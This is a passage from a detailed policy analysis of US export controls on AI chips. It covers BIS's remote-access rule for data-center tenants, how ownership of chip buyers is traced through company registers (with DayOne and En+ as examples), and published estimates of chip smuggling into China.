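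## Applying the ownership test to customers who rent computing power

Making G42 an American company would put its chips under American ownership, but G42 could still rent them to a Chinese company. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has applied its headquarters and parent test to a data center's tenants as well as its owner. Section 744.24 of the EAR, the main part of the remote access rule, requires a supplier to get a license before sending AI chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries.

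### Why a test of the owner misses the tenant

A company that rents AI chips logs in, loads its own software and data, runs the chips for as long as it pays, and downloads the results. The data center's owner keeps the hardware and usually knows how busy the chips are, but knows much less about what they are computing.

A company owned by a Malaysian family could rent 2,000 H100s in Penang to a Shanghai developer without hiding anything, since suppliers who traced every shareholder would find only Malaysians. A better check on the buyer might expose a smuggler's front company, but it would find nothing wrong here. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as a path of least resistance for restricted companies that want to get around the limits on shipping chips.

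### What BIS did about rented computing before November 2026

According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS advised for nearly twenty years that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The law firm Wiley reports that BIS also did not treat a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

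That reasoning works well when the program is what needs protecting, but less well for AI, because a training run produces a new model that the tenant can download and use anywhere.

BIS kept the advice when it restricted AI chips in 2022 and 2023, though it now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered a data center's main tenant. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power favored buyers could rent to outsiders, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

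In guidance the same month, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew both that a cloud provider would train models for companies from restricted countries and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A site of that size can run roughly 7,000 H100s, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling. A Shanghai company that wanted to train a chatbot could still rent computing power, and few suppliers would learn that a tenant's model was meant for an intelligence service.

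### What section 744.24 requires

The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country when the supplier has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. It covers chips, servers, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that no license exceptions are available unless BIS provides otherwise, and that BIS can require a license by informing a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk. This lets BIS require licenses below the 12 million threshold.

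BIS reviews applications case by case, but a Chinese company's Singapore branch that wants to buy H100s still faces a presumption of denial, according to Katten. A data center that wants to rent H100s to that branch therefore has better odds. This makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can take back a chip after a sale.

As lawyers quote the rule, once a data center provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries, a supplier who knows this needs a license for every AI chip it sends there, including chips for a local hospital. That may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

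### The threshold in chips

A data center crosses the threshold when it provides 758 H100s to companies from restricted countries. National Law Review estimates that the B300, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of 54,000, so 223 of them would cross the threshold.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
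| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Three racks of B300s total 11.7 million TPP, so a Chinese customer can rent up to three whole racks before the operator's suppliers need a license.

The threshold is based on capacity and apparently not on how long a tenant rents it. A tenant that rents 758 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 757 for three years does not. At a third of their peak speed, 757 H100s would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year, so they would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26, the size of training run at which the AI Diffusion Rule limited rentals.

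WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies receive more than twice that amount as a small order. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies from restricted countries could not use the small-order exception. Still, a medium-sized business could exceed the new BIS threshold. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key subjects in the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

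### Linked data centers and indirect customers

An operator could stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings, so BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers." These are sites that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, and a digital connection between them is enough. A Chinese tenant with 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 at a linked site in Tokyo is therefore counted as having 800. Many cloud providers routinely copy data between regions, so a global company may have linked most of its data centers.

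The definition leaves a gap because it concerns the sites, not the tenant. A Shanghai developer could rent 757 H100s from each of 12 unrelated operators, for a total of 9,084, and no operator would need to know about the others. Spreading one training run over 12 sites would be slow and awkward, and might itself link the sites. But the developer could run separate experiments at each site, or use the chips to serve a finished model to its customers.

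BIS was more thorough about intermediaries. According to the preamble quoted by Holland & Knight, the rule also applies when a tenant from an unrestricted country trains or helps train models for a company from a restricted country, or provides models to one. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by hiring a Japanese contractor to rent the chips and do the training.

"Providing" models could be read broadly. Suppose a Paris developer rents 2,000 H100s in Norway, trains a model and publishes it for anyone to download. If a Hangzhou company downloads it, the developer has arguably provided a model to a Chinese company. BIS probably didn't mean this, since the same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But a cautious supplier might still ask tenants about publishing their models.

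### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS exempts computing power that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems," such as the software that picks the next video in an app. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and its own checks to BIS.

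BIS excludes recommender systems because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the chips are just as capable of training a language model, and a supplier can't see whether customers use them for that at night, when fewer people are shopping. The exclusion may also be unreliable. Katten found a statement in the preamble that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license, and advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

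### One data center with three tenants

Suppose a Seattle cloud company runs a data center in Osaka with 10,000 H100s, and a Taiwanese server maker has an order to supply 1,000 more. Shipping the chips to Japan does not require a license based on destination. Three of the data center's tenants have some connection to China.

| Tenant | H100s rented | Does the rule count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai AI developer | 500 (7.9 million TPP) | Yes, because of its parent |
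| Tokyo software company with only Japanese shareholders, which uses 400 of its chips to train a model for a Shenzhen carmaker | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes, for at least the 400 |
| Shopping app company in Hangzhou, which uses its chips only to rank products | 2,000 (31.7 million TPP) | No, if the supplier files the report |

The Singapore subsidiary is under the threshold by itself. The Tokyo company is also under it if only the 400 chips count, since they total 6.3 million TPP. But BIS's wording refers to a data center that provides access to such a customer, which could mean that all 1,000 chips count. In that case, the Tokyo company alone would trigger the license requirement.

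Even on the narrower count, the two tenants together use 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP. The server maker then needs to know whether to combine the tenants' totals. The preamble refers at one point to computing power for "an entity" from a restricted country, while the regulation, as National Law Review describes it, refers to "companies." Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which suggests that unrelated tenants count separately. The server maker would still be safer combining the totals and applying for a license.

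The Hangzhou company could unintentionally settle the question by also using its chips to write product descriptions. It would then lose the exclusion, and its 2,000 chips are more than two and a half times the threshold.

### No exemption for American operators

The result in Osaka would be the same if the operator were Japanese, because the test applies to the customer's parent, not the operator's. WilmerHale notes that BIS included no exception for data centers run by companies headquartered in the United States.

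This differs from the rule for Malaysia and the four other countries, where an American headquarters removes the license requirement. American ownership may discourage smuggling because the US government can punish the owner. But cloud companies rented computing power to Chinese customers openly and, as most lawyers understood it, legally, so American companies had the same reason to do it as Malaysian ones. The Seattle company can still bring H100s into Johor without a license if its supplier files monthly reports, but not if the supplier knows that Chinese tenants there will pass the threshold.

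American operators have an advantage at home. Section 744.24 does not apply to chips in an Oregon data center because they have never left the country, according to National Law Review. If the Seattle company moved its Singapore tenant from Osaka to Oregon, the tenant could rent ten times as many chips. BIS might defend this by saying that American investigators can reach an Oregon data center more easily, but a model trained in Oregon is as useful in Shanghai as one trained in Osaka.

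### When a data center won't disclose its customers

A server maker usually can't see who rents the computers it sells, so BIS expects it to find out from the data center. Under a note to section 744.24, the supplier must obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt another way, get a license or drop the sale.

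The presumption also affects innocent data centers. A Dutch cloud company might refuse to give a server maker the names of its 3,000 customers because competitors could use the list. It might offer an outside auditor's confirmation instead, and BIS would then have to decide whether that is "sufficient information."

The presumption does not solve the problem of false answers. If a tenant conceals its Chinese parent and the Dutch company passes on the false information in good faith, the supplier has what BIS asked for and probably lacks knowledge of the violation.

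The checks must also determine whether "any" customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in restricted countries. This wording appears to set no minimum for the customer's size or the shareholder's stake. Read literally, it requires the Dutch company to look into a customer that rents eight chips, and a large public company would count as partly Chinese-owned if a Shanghai pension fund held a few of its shares. The AI Diffusion Rule did exempt very small holdings in publicly traded companies.

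A test that counts control as well as ownership covers companies that a check of shareholdings alone would miss, such as Straits Compute, the invented Singapore company whose Chinese shareholder has a minority of the equity but most of the votes. If Straits Compute rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka, the operator should discover that shareholder's control. But the server maker needs a license only if the license requirement itself takes account of control, as Holland & Knight and Jones Day read it.

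### Existing tenants and later changes

Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from restricted countries must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. BIS did not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the 12 million threshold to apply. Operators must have obtained the license by the deadline, not just applied for it, and the EAR allow the government up to 90 days to decide an application. An operator that applied in December could therefore still be waiting for a decision when the deadline passes.

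It is also unclear what the license would permit. In these cases the chips arrived before the rule took effect and the tenant hasn't changed, so there is no new shipment to authorize. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition the license would lift. BIS says an operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions." That is a serious threat to a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but not to one that expects to use its current chips until they wear out.

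For changes after November 19, BIS applies its rule that switching to a prohibited use counts as a transfer within the country. If the Osaka operator replaces a Japanese tenant with a Shanghai one and crosses the threshold, it needs a license even though the chips have not moved. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including secondhand buyers. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about it, a duty that Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) traces to section 744.24(e). The warning makes it harder for an operator to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

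BIS would have trouble collecting a fine from an operator with no American assets. Perhaps for this reason, the Commerce Department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. BIS lists import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system as possible consequences.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes it to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Critics object that computing power is a service rather than an item. WilmerHale writes that BIS "appears to assert an expansion" of its authority by regulating the service foreign companies provide with their chips, and doubts that the act clearly supports every part of the rule. The act does give BIS power over some services, but that power concerns Americans' activities and particular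 purposes such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. A court could infer that Congress did not intend BIS to regulate a Malaysian company's rental business.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls." Its best argument is that section 744.24 mostly regulates hardware. BIS has long required licenses for otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows they will go into a missile or a nuclear program. Whether a server will end up being used for a Chinese company is a similar question, and the supplier needs the license for the server.

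This defense is strongest for new shipments. It is weaker for changes of tenant. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, and a new tenant can plausibly be either, but BIS itself has advised that a cloud provider transfers nothing to its customer. The defense is weakest for the 90-day requirement for existing services, where nothing has moved or changed. BIS could probably still carry out its threat, because it can refuse licenses or add a company to the Entity List without relying on section 744.24.

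The rule's origins may encourage a legal challenge. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS's interpretation has carried less weight in court since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

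Challenging BIS in court would be difficult because Congress exempted the agency's work under the 2018 act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency decisions. A company would probably have to argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, or wait until BIS penalized it and raise the argument as a defense. Many suppliers will comply instead, since a lawsuit could put their other licenses at risk.

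### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle most of the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it on January 12, 2026. Sponsors of the Senate version include Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

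Both sides of the dispute over whether BIS already has authority over remote access can cite the bill. Latham & Watkins describes it as expanding BIS's authority, and critics ask why BIS lobbied for an expansion if it already had the power. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as clarifying that existing authority covers some forms of remote access. An agency can sensibly ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has, and courts usually give little weight to a bill that Congress failed to pass.

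If the bill passed, BIS could regulate rentals directly, without treating a change of tenant as a transfer of hardware. It might also be able to cover data centers in Oregon, because the bill is about access rather than shipment, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to cover chips hosted in the United States. But an operator facing a penalty for a rental in 2024 could argue that Congress had just granted a power that BIS lacked at the time, unless the final text ruled that argument out.

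## Finding out who owns and controls a buyer

A supplier of AI chips can break the rules by misjudging who owns its customer, but it has no official register to check. It has to rely on company filings, contracts and the customer's own statements, each of which is incomplete.

Suppose a distributor in Taipei receives an order for 1,000 H100s from Lindau Compute, a fictional data center company in Frankfurt. Shipping AI chips to Germany does not in itself require a license, so whether this sale needs one depends on who owns or controls Lindau.

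### Tracing the shareholders

The distributor must first establish which legal entity is buying. Several companies in a group may have "Lindau" in their names but different owners, so the distributor needs an official extract with a registration number. It then checks whether the same company is paying, taking delivery and running the servers. If not, it needs to check the other companies too.

Screening these names against the US government's lists is quick, but the National Law Review warns that finding no match will prove little if the Affiliates Rule returns in January. Addresses can also help, and Kharon notes that BIS began listing some without company names in 2024. Sharing a listed address doesn't alone bring a company under the Affiliates Rule, but BIS expects exporters to check that company more carefully.

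The next step is to follow the shareholders upward. The German commercial register shows that Lindau belongs to a holding company in Singapore. The Singapore registry sells a profile of that company, with three shareholders:

- Lindau's German founder, with 40 percent
- a Hong Kong company, with 45 percent
- a company in the British Virgin Islands, with 15 percent

The Hong Kong company's annual return lists a manufacturer in Shenzhen as its only shareholder. The British Virgin Islands doesn't make shareholders' names public, so ownership can't be traced further through public records there.

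The distributor can now add up the stakes. If the Shenzhen manufacturer also owns the British Virgin Islands company, it has 60 percent, Lindau has a Chinese parent, and the sale needs a license. If the founder owns that company, he has 55 percent and the sale probably doesn't need one. The result depends on the smallest stake, which is also the one with the least evidence. (If the manufacturer were on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were in force, the distributor would need a license unless it could resolve the question.)

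Even when an exporter knows the stakes, it can sometimes calculate ownership in two ways. Suppose the Hong Kong company owns 45 of the holding company's 100 shares and has also made it a loan convertible into 10 new shares. The Hong Kong company owns 45 percent today but would own 55 of 110 shares, exactly half, after converting the loan. An exporter would be wise to ask BIS which figure counts.

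### Looking for control and for the person behind a nominee

A shareholder with 45 percent may still control the company. The evidence is in the articles of association, the shareholders' agreement, loan contracts and any contract to manage the business. Under the Affiliates Rule, as quoted by Mondaq (2025), exporters should look for "overlapping board membership or other indicia of control." Directors are the easiest to check because many registries publish their names. However, a common Chinese name written in Latin letters can match thousands of people. Shareholders' agreements are usually private. The distributor can ask for Lindau's, but may receive a copy with the relevant clauses blacked out.

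The distributor also has to find the beneficial owner of the 15 percent. It may learn that the only shareholder of the British Virgin Islands company is an employee of a firm that sets up companies for clients. This person is a nominee, who holds the shares for someone else. The distributor can ask for a signed declaration and an identity document from the real owner, but the person who supplies them may be another nominee.

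The source of an owner's money is often better evidence of who controls a company than its ownership documents. If someone with no visible fortune paid $20 million for a stake in a buyer, the money probably came from somebody else. But a distributor can't demand bank records. Prosecutors can, but according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*, they have to subpoena one bank after another to learn who is behind a shell company, and often get thin or inaccurate answers.

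Suppliers therefore often have to rely on what the customer tells them about who owns and controls it. A signed declaration doesn't prove that the customer told the truth, but it is still useful because it shows that the supplier asked and gives investigators a false statement to pursue if the customer lied.

### What company registers show

Most registries let the public see the registered shareholders, who may be nominees, but let only officials see the beneficial owners. The table outlines access in the places that matter most for the ownership and headquarters rules. Governments change access rules fairly often, so a supplier should confirm the current ones.

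| Place | What anyone can look up | Stake at which companies must identify beneficial owners, and who sees the names |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Directors and shareholders, for a small fee | 25%; officials only |
| Malaysia | Directors and shareholders, for a small fee | 20%; mainly officials |
| United Arab Emirates | Depends on the registrar; often little more than the trade license | 25%; officials only |
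| Hong Kong | Directors and shareholders, from filings | 25%; officials only |
| Brazil | Partners in limited companies, free of charge, but usually not shareholders in corporations | 25%; officials only |
| US states | Usually the company's status and registered agent, sometimes its managers; rarely its owners | No federal report for companies formed in the United States |

The UAE is the hardest foreign case because each emirate and dozens of free zones register companies separately. Singapore has begun to mark nominee shareholders as nominees on the public record. This is a useful warning sign for suppliers, but only officials can see the names of the people behind the nominees.

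These registers also have weaknesses that better access wouldn't fix. They mostly record what companies report, and a Hong Kong return can be almost a year old. They leave out small stakes too. The customer checks in the remote access rule apparently set no minimum stake for beneficial owners, but no register in the table would reliably reveal one with 5 percent.

Stock market rules often produce better evidence than company registers. American public companies must disclose shareholders who own more than 5 percent, and a company selling shares to the public must describe its owners and main customers, so a supplier can learn a lot about a listed data center company in an afternoon.

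### The repeal of ownership reporting for American companies

The United States briefly had a beneficial ownership register. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes office, who owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control over them. The requirement took effect in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies. They had filed about 15 million reports when the Trump administration narrowed the requirement to foreign firms in March 2025.

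The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), dated August 11, made the change permanent. Companies formed in the United States no longer have to report anyone, even if all their owners are foreign. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must still report their foreign owners but not their American ones. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it holds on Americans, by February 2027 according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*.

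Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old reporting requirement burdensome and said its repeal did not compromise national security. The department also argued that indiscriminate collection was of little value to law enforcement. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, followed by two county prosecutors in November. The states say fewer than 30,000 companies still have to report, and that a foreign company can avoid reporting by creating an American subsidiary, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. The exemptions remain in force for now, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

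The repeal changes little for the distributor in Taipei, because the FinCEN register was never open to the public. It matters more for BIS, which could have asked FinCEN for a company's report during an investigation, and most for the license exemption that BIS gives American buyers in Malaysia and four other countries.

The largest cloud companies were exempt from FinCEN reporting even under the 2024 rules because they have more than 20 American employees, an American office and over $5 million in sales. Most disclose their main shareholders anyway under stock market rules. The register covered smaller private companies, including the kind a smuggler might set up. In 2024, a Houston company that a Malaysian businessman set up to order servers for Johor would have had to name him. It no longer has to report anyone, but if he used a Malaysian company with a registered branch in Texas, that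 company would have to report him.

BIS is giving its most generous treatment to the companies whose owners are hardest to look up. The monthly reports on exempt sales name the buyer's ultimate parent, but that helps little if the parent is a newly formed American company whose shareholders are unknown. BIS could fix this without Congress or FinCEN by requiring exempt buyers to certify their beneficial owners, perhaps with an exception for companies traded on an American exchange. A private cloud company that really is American could complete the certification in minutes.

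### When ownership changes: DayOne

A buyer's ownership or control can also change after the check, so the distributor should repeat it before each large delivery, and its contract should require the buyer to report changes. The National Law Review advises exporters to review their agreements for change-of-control notices and rights to hold or cancel shipments.

A buyer's ownership and control can change substantially, as they did at DayOne, a data center company headquartered in Singapore. GDS, one of China's largest data center operators, set it up in 2022 as its international arm, GDS International. In December 2024 outside investors put in $1.2 billion, and GDS's stake fell from 52.7 to 35.6 percent. GDS stopped counting the business as a subsidiary and said it would not have the right to appoint most of the directors, according to The Standard's *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise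 over US1 billion sources say*. The company took the name DayOne a month later.

In January 2026, DayOne agreed to buy back $385 million of its shares from GDS. That sale and another funding round had reduced GDS's stake to 19.4 percent when DayOne filed to list on Nasdaq in October, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*. DayOne very likely had a Chinese parent under BIS's 2023 test until the end of 2024 and probably hasn't had one since, a change that didn't require moving any building or server.

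GDS has also profited from reducing its stake in DayOne. The 35.6 percent stake was worth about $1.3 billion at the price investors paid in 2024. GDS (2026) valued its remaining stake after the buyback at more than $2.2 billion and planned to spend the $385 million on its business in China. GDS's *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports $141.5 million of income from companies it partly owns, mainly a gain from the dilution of its DayOne stake.

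Control of DayOne did change, at least on paper. DayOne says it has its own management, board and investors and is not part of GDS's corporate structure. But William Huang, who founded and runs GDS, also chairs DayOne, and weighted voting rights at GDS give one shareholder more power than his equity would. To judge the link between the companies, an exporter would have to look at both the 19.4 percent stake and the shared chairman, because the chairman alone would make the link seem stronger than it is.

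Fast-growing data center companies need a lot of money, and new investors dilute old ones, so it would be unfair to treat these deals as a scheme to get around export rules. Mingtiandi, a news site on Asian property, reports that analysts saw the name change as a way to distance the company from Shanghai amid geopolitical risks, and perhaps to prepare for a listing. Both motives are lawful, but an ownership test cannot reliably distinguish them from evasion.

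DayOne's owners may not be the right people to check. *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that the company rents out space, power and cooling, and that its customers install their own servers. One customer accounted for 69.2 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. The prospectus doesn't name it, but the DoNews article cites a report by The Information that identified it as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. If ByteDance buys AI chips for these buildings, the 2023 test applies to ByteDance, however small GDS's stake in DayOne becomes.

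### When a regulator negotiates the restructuring: En+

In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including En+ Group, the holding company for the Russian aluminum producer Rusal. Deripaska then cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent under government supervision. In January 2019 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on En+, Rusal and a related power company, but not on Deripaska himself.

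Treasury's 50 percent rule would have required only that Deripaska own less than half of En+. The settlement also capped his votes at 35 percent, required a majority of independent directors on En+'s board, and barred him from receiving dividends while he remained under sanctions. En+ had to report to Treasury and submit to audits.

The voting cap matters because a shareholder can win a vote without holding a majority of the votes. A shareholder with a fraction *s* of the votes wins alone if the others cast fewer than *s* between them, which happens when turnout among the other shares is below *s* / (1 − *s*).

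| Largest shareholder's votes | Wins alone unless turnout among the others reaches |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 35% | 54% |
| 45% | 82% |
| 49% | 96% |

If Deripaska's votes had matched his 44.95 percent stake, he would have won unless about 82 percent of the other shares had voted against him. With 35 percent of the votes, he would win unless 54 percent of the other shares voted against him, which is a realistic turnout for large investors.

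Critics thought Treasury had still let Deripaska keep too much. The New York Times reported in January 2019 that the deal left him and his allies with a combined majority of En+. An ownership rule doesn't count shares held by a listed party's friends or relatives unless the regulator can show that the listed party is the real owner.

The settlement is a better model than an ownership percentage alone, but it took months of negotiation over one company that mattered to world aluminum supply. BIS could negotiate a similar settlement with G42, but not with every server buyer that has a 45 percent shareholder.

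Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of owners who cut their stakes after a listing or a new ownership rule, so it is hard to say how common this is. The firms that sell ownership data could probably find out. If companies reacted to the Affiliates Rule by cutting their stakes, holdings just below 50 percent should have become more common since September 2025.

### Two kinds of error

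Any ownership test will clear some dangerous buyers and stop some harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 companies want AI chips and a suspect party controls 20 of them. It controls eight through a majority stake, seven through a stake of 25 to 49 percent, and five through smaller stakes, loans or contracts. Among the 980 harmless companies, two have a passive suspect investor with exactly half the shares, 20 have one with 25 to 49 percent, and 150 have a weaker tie, such as a 3 percent holding by a Chinese pension fund. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

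| Test | Controlled buyers it catches, out of 20 | Harmless buyers it flags | Harmless share of all flagged buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 50% or more | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Stake of 25% or more | 15 | 22 | 59% |
| Any stake, loan or other tie | 20 | 172 | 90% |

The 50 percent threshold misses every buyer that a suspect party controls with a 45 percent stake. The broad test flags all of them, but nine out of ten companies it flags are harmless, because harmless companies are far more common. An overworked licensing office might then give each case less attention and miss some of the dangerous ones.

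How much each error matters depends on what happens to a flagged buyer. A ban would seriously hurt a harmless buyer, whereas a license application would mean legal fees and a delay of up to about 90 days. A single missed buyer can receive thousands of chips. This is a reason to apply a wider test to large orders than to small ones, but no current BIS ownership test explicitly makes that distinction.

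### Ways to make the test harder to sidestep

The simplest remedy is to lower the ownership threshold. If BIS set it at 25 percent, it would match the level at which companies in Singapore, Hong Kong, the UAE and Brazil already have to identify their beneficial owners. A buyer would usually have its owners on file, even if the supplier couldn't look them up. But owners would start keeping their stakes at 24.9 percent to stay under the threshold.

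A list of control factors would cover some of those cases. BIS could require a license if a restricted party holds at least 10 percent and also has a listed form of influence, such as a shared chairman, a veto over the budget, extra votes or a contract to run the site. A closed list is narrower than the remote access rule's phrase "ownership or control," but a distributor can ask a customer a yes-or-no question about each item. This rule would not cover a lender or manager with no shares unless BIS listed those roles separately.

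BIS could also set a look-back period, so that a stake still counts for some time after the owner sells it. The table applies these ideas to GDS's stake in DayOne, treating GDS as the suspect owner only for illustration.

| Rule | Before December 2024 (52.7%) | During 2025 (35.6%) | October 2026 (19.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| 25% or more | Inside | Inside | Outside |
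| 10% or more, plus a shared chairman | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 50% or more at any time in the past two years | Inside | Inside | Inside, until the end of 2026 |

A rolling two-year period only delays the reward for selling shares. A stricter rule would use a fixed date. BIS could test ownership on the day before it announced the rule, which would remove any reward for selling shares between the announcement and the first shipment. But a fixed date also counts owners who have since sold to an unrelated party and kept nothing, so buyers would need a way to show BIS that the sale was real. Treasury's March 2026 advisory on sham transactions is a starting point for judging whether it was.

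The duty to report changes would probably cost the least of these measures, and it would help at any threshold BIS chose. A buyer would have to tell both its supplier and BIS within, say, 30 days if a restricted party's stake crossed the threshold or one of the listed control factors appeared. BIS could refuse further chips to a buyer that failed to report, and a supplier that had received a notice could no longer claim, on the next order, that it didn't know.

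## Testing ownership rules against known diversion

Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have documented enough diversion to check the ownership tests against real buyers. The evidence is patchy because courts have not decided most of the cases, and smugglers who were not caught may have behaved differently. But in several of the best-documented cases, a supplier who traced every registered shareholder would have found no Chinese parent.

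### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Later researchers built on this estimate. CNAS modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies order directly from chip and server makers and send part of each order on to China. CNAS chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies, and ran a simulation that drew values at random from those ranges.

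CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable."

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Epoch is 90 percent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half.

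Epoch added up the chips in cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. For a second estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each probably sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and Epoch blended the results.

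The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's central guess is about 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators know of 100,000 chips that reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of 125,000, and a rate of 10 percent implies a million. Megaspeed and the Supermicro servers make up 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list, so the estimate would fall substantially if either case turned out to be much smaller than alleged.

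The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Its agreement with Epoch is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch used CNAS's numbers for dealers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

Trade records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so could different customs methods. China may record where a server was assembled, while Malaysia may record the first place it was sent.

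Researchers who look for individual shipments find much less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named, and smugglers rarely label a shipment correctly.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

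ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely in early 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The researcher added up known clusters abroad, such as one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, estimated capacity elsewhere from tender documents and news reports, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported rentals. ChinaTalk considers this the least certain part of its estimate that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total.

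King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million. The lower number comes from reported deals. The upper number is a ceiling because it counts everything left on the rental market after subtracting chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, chips sold to China and chips that American AI developers use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

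| Source | What it counts | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
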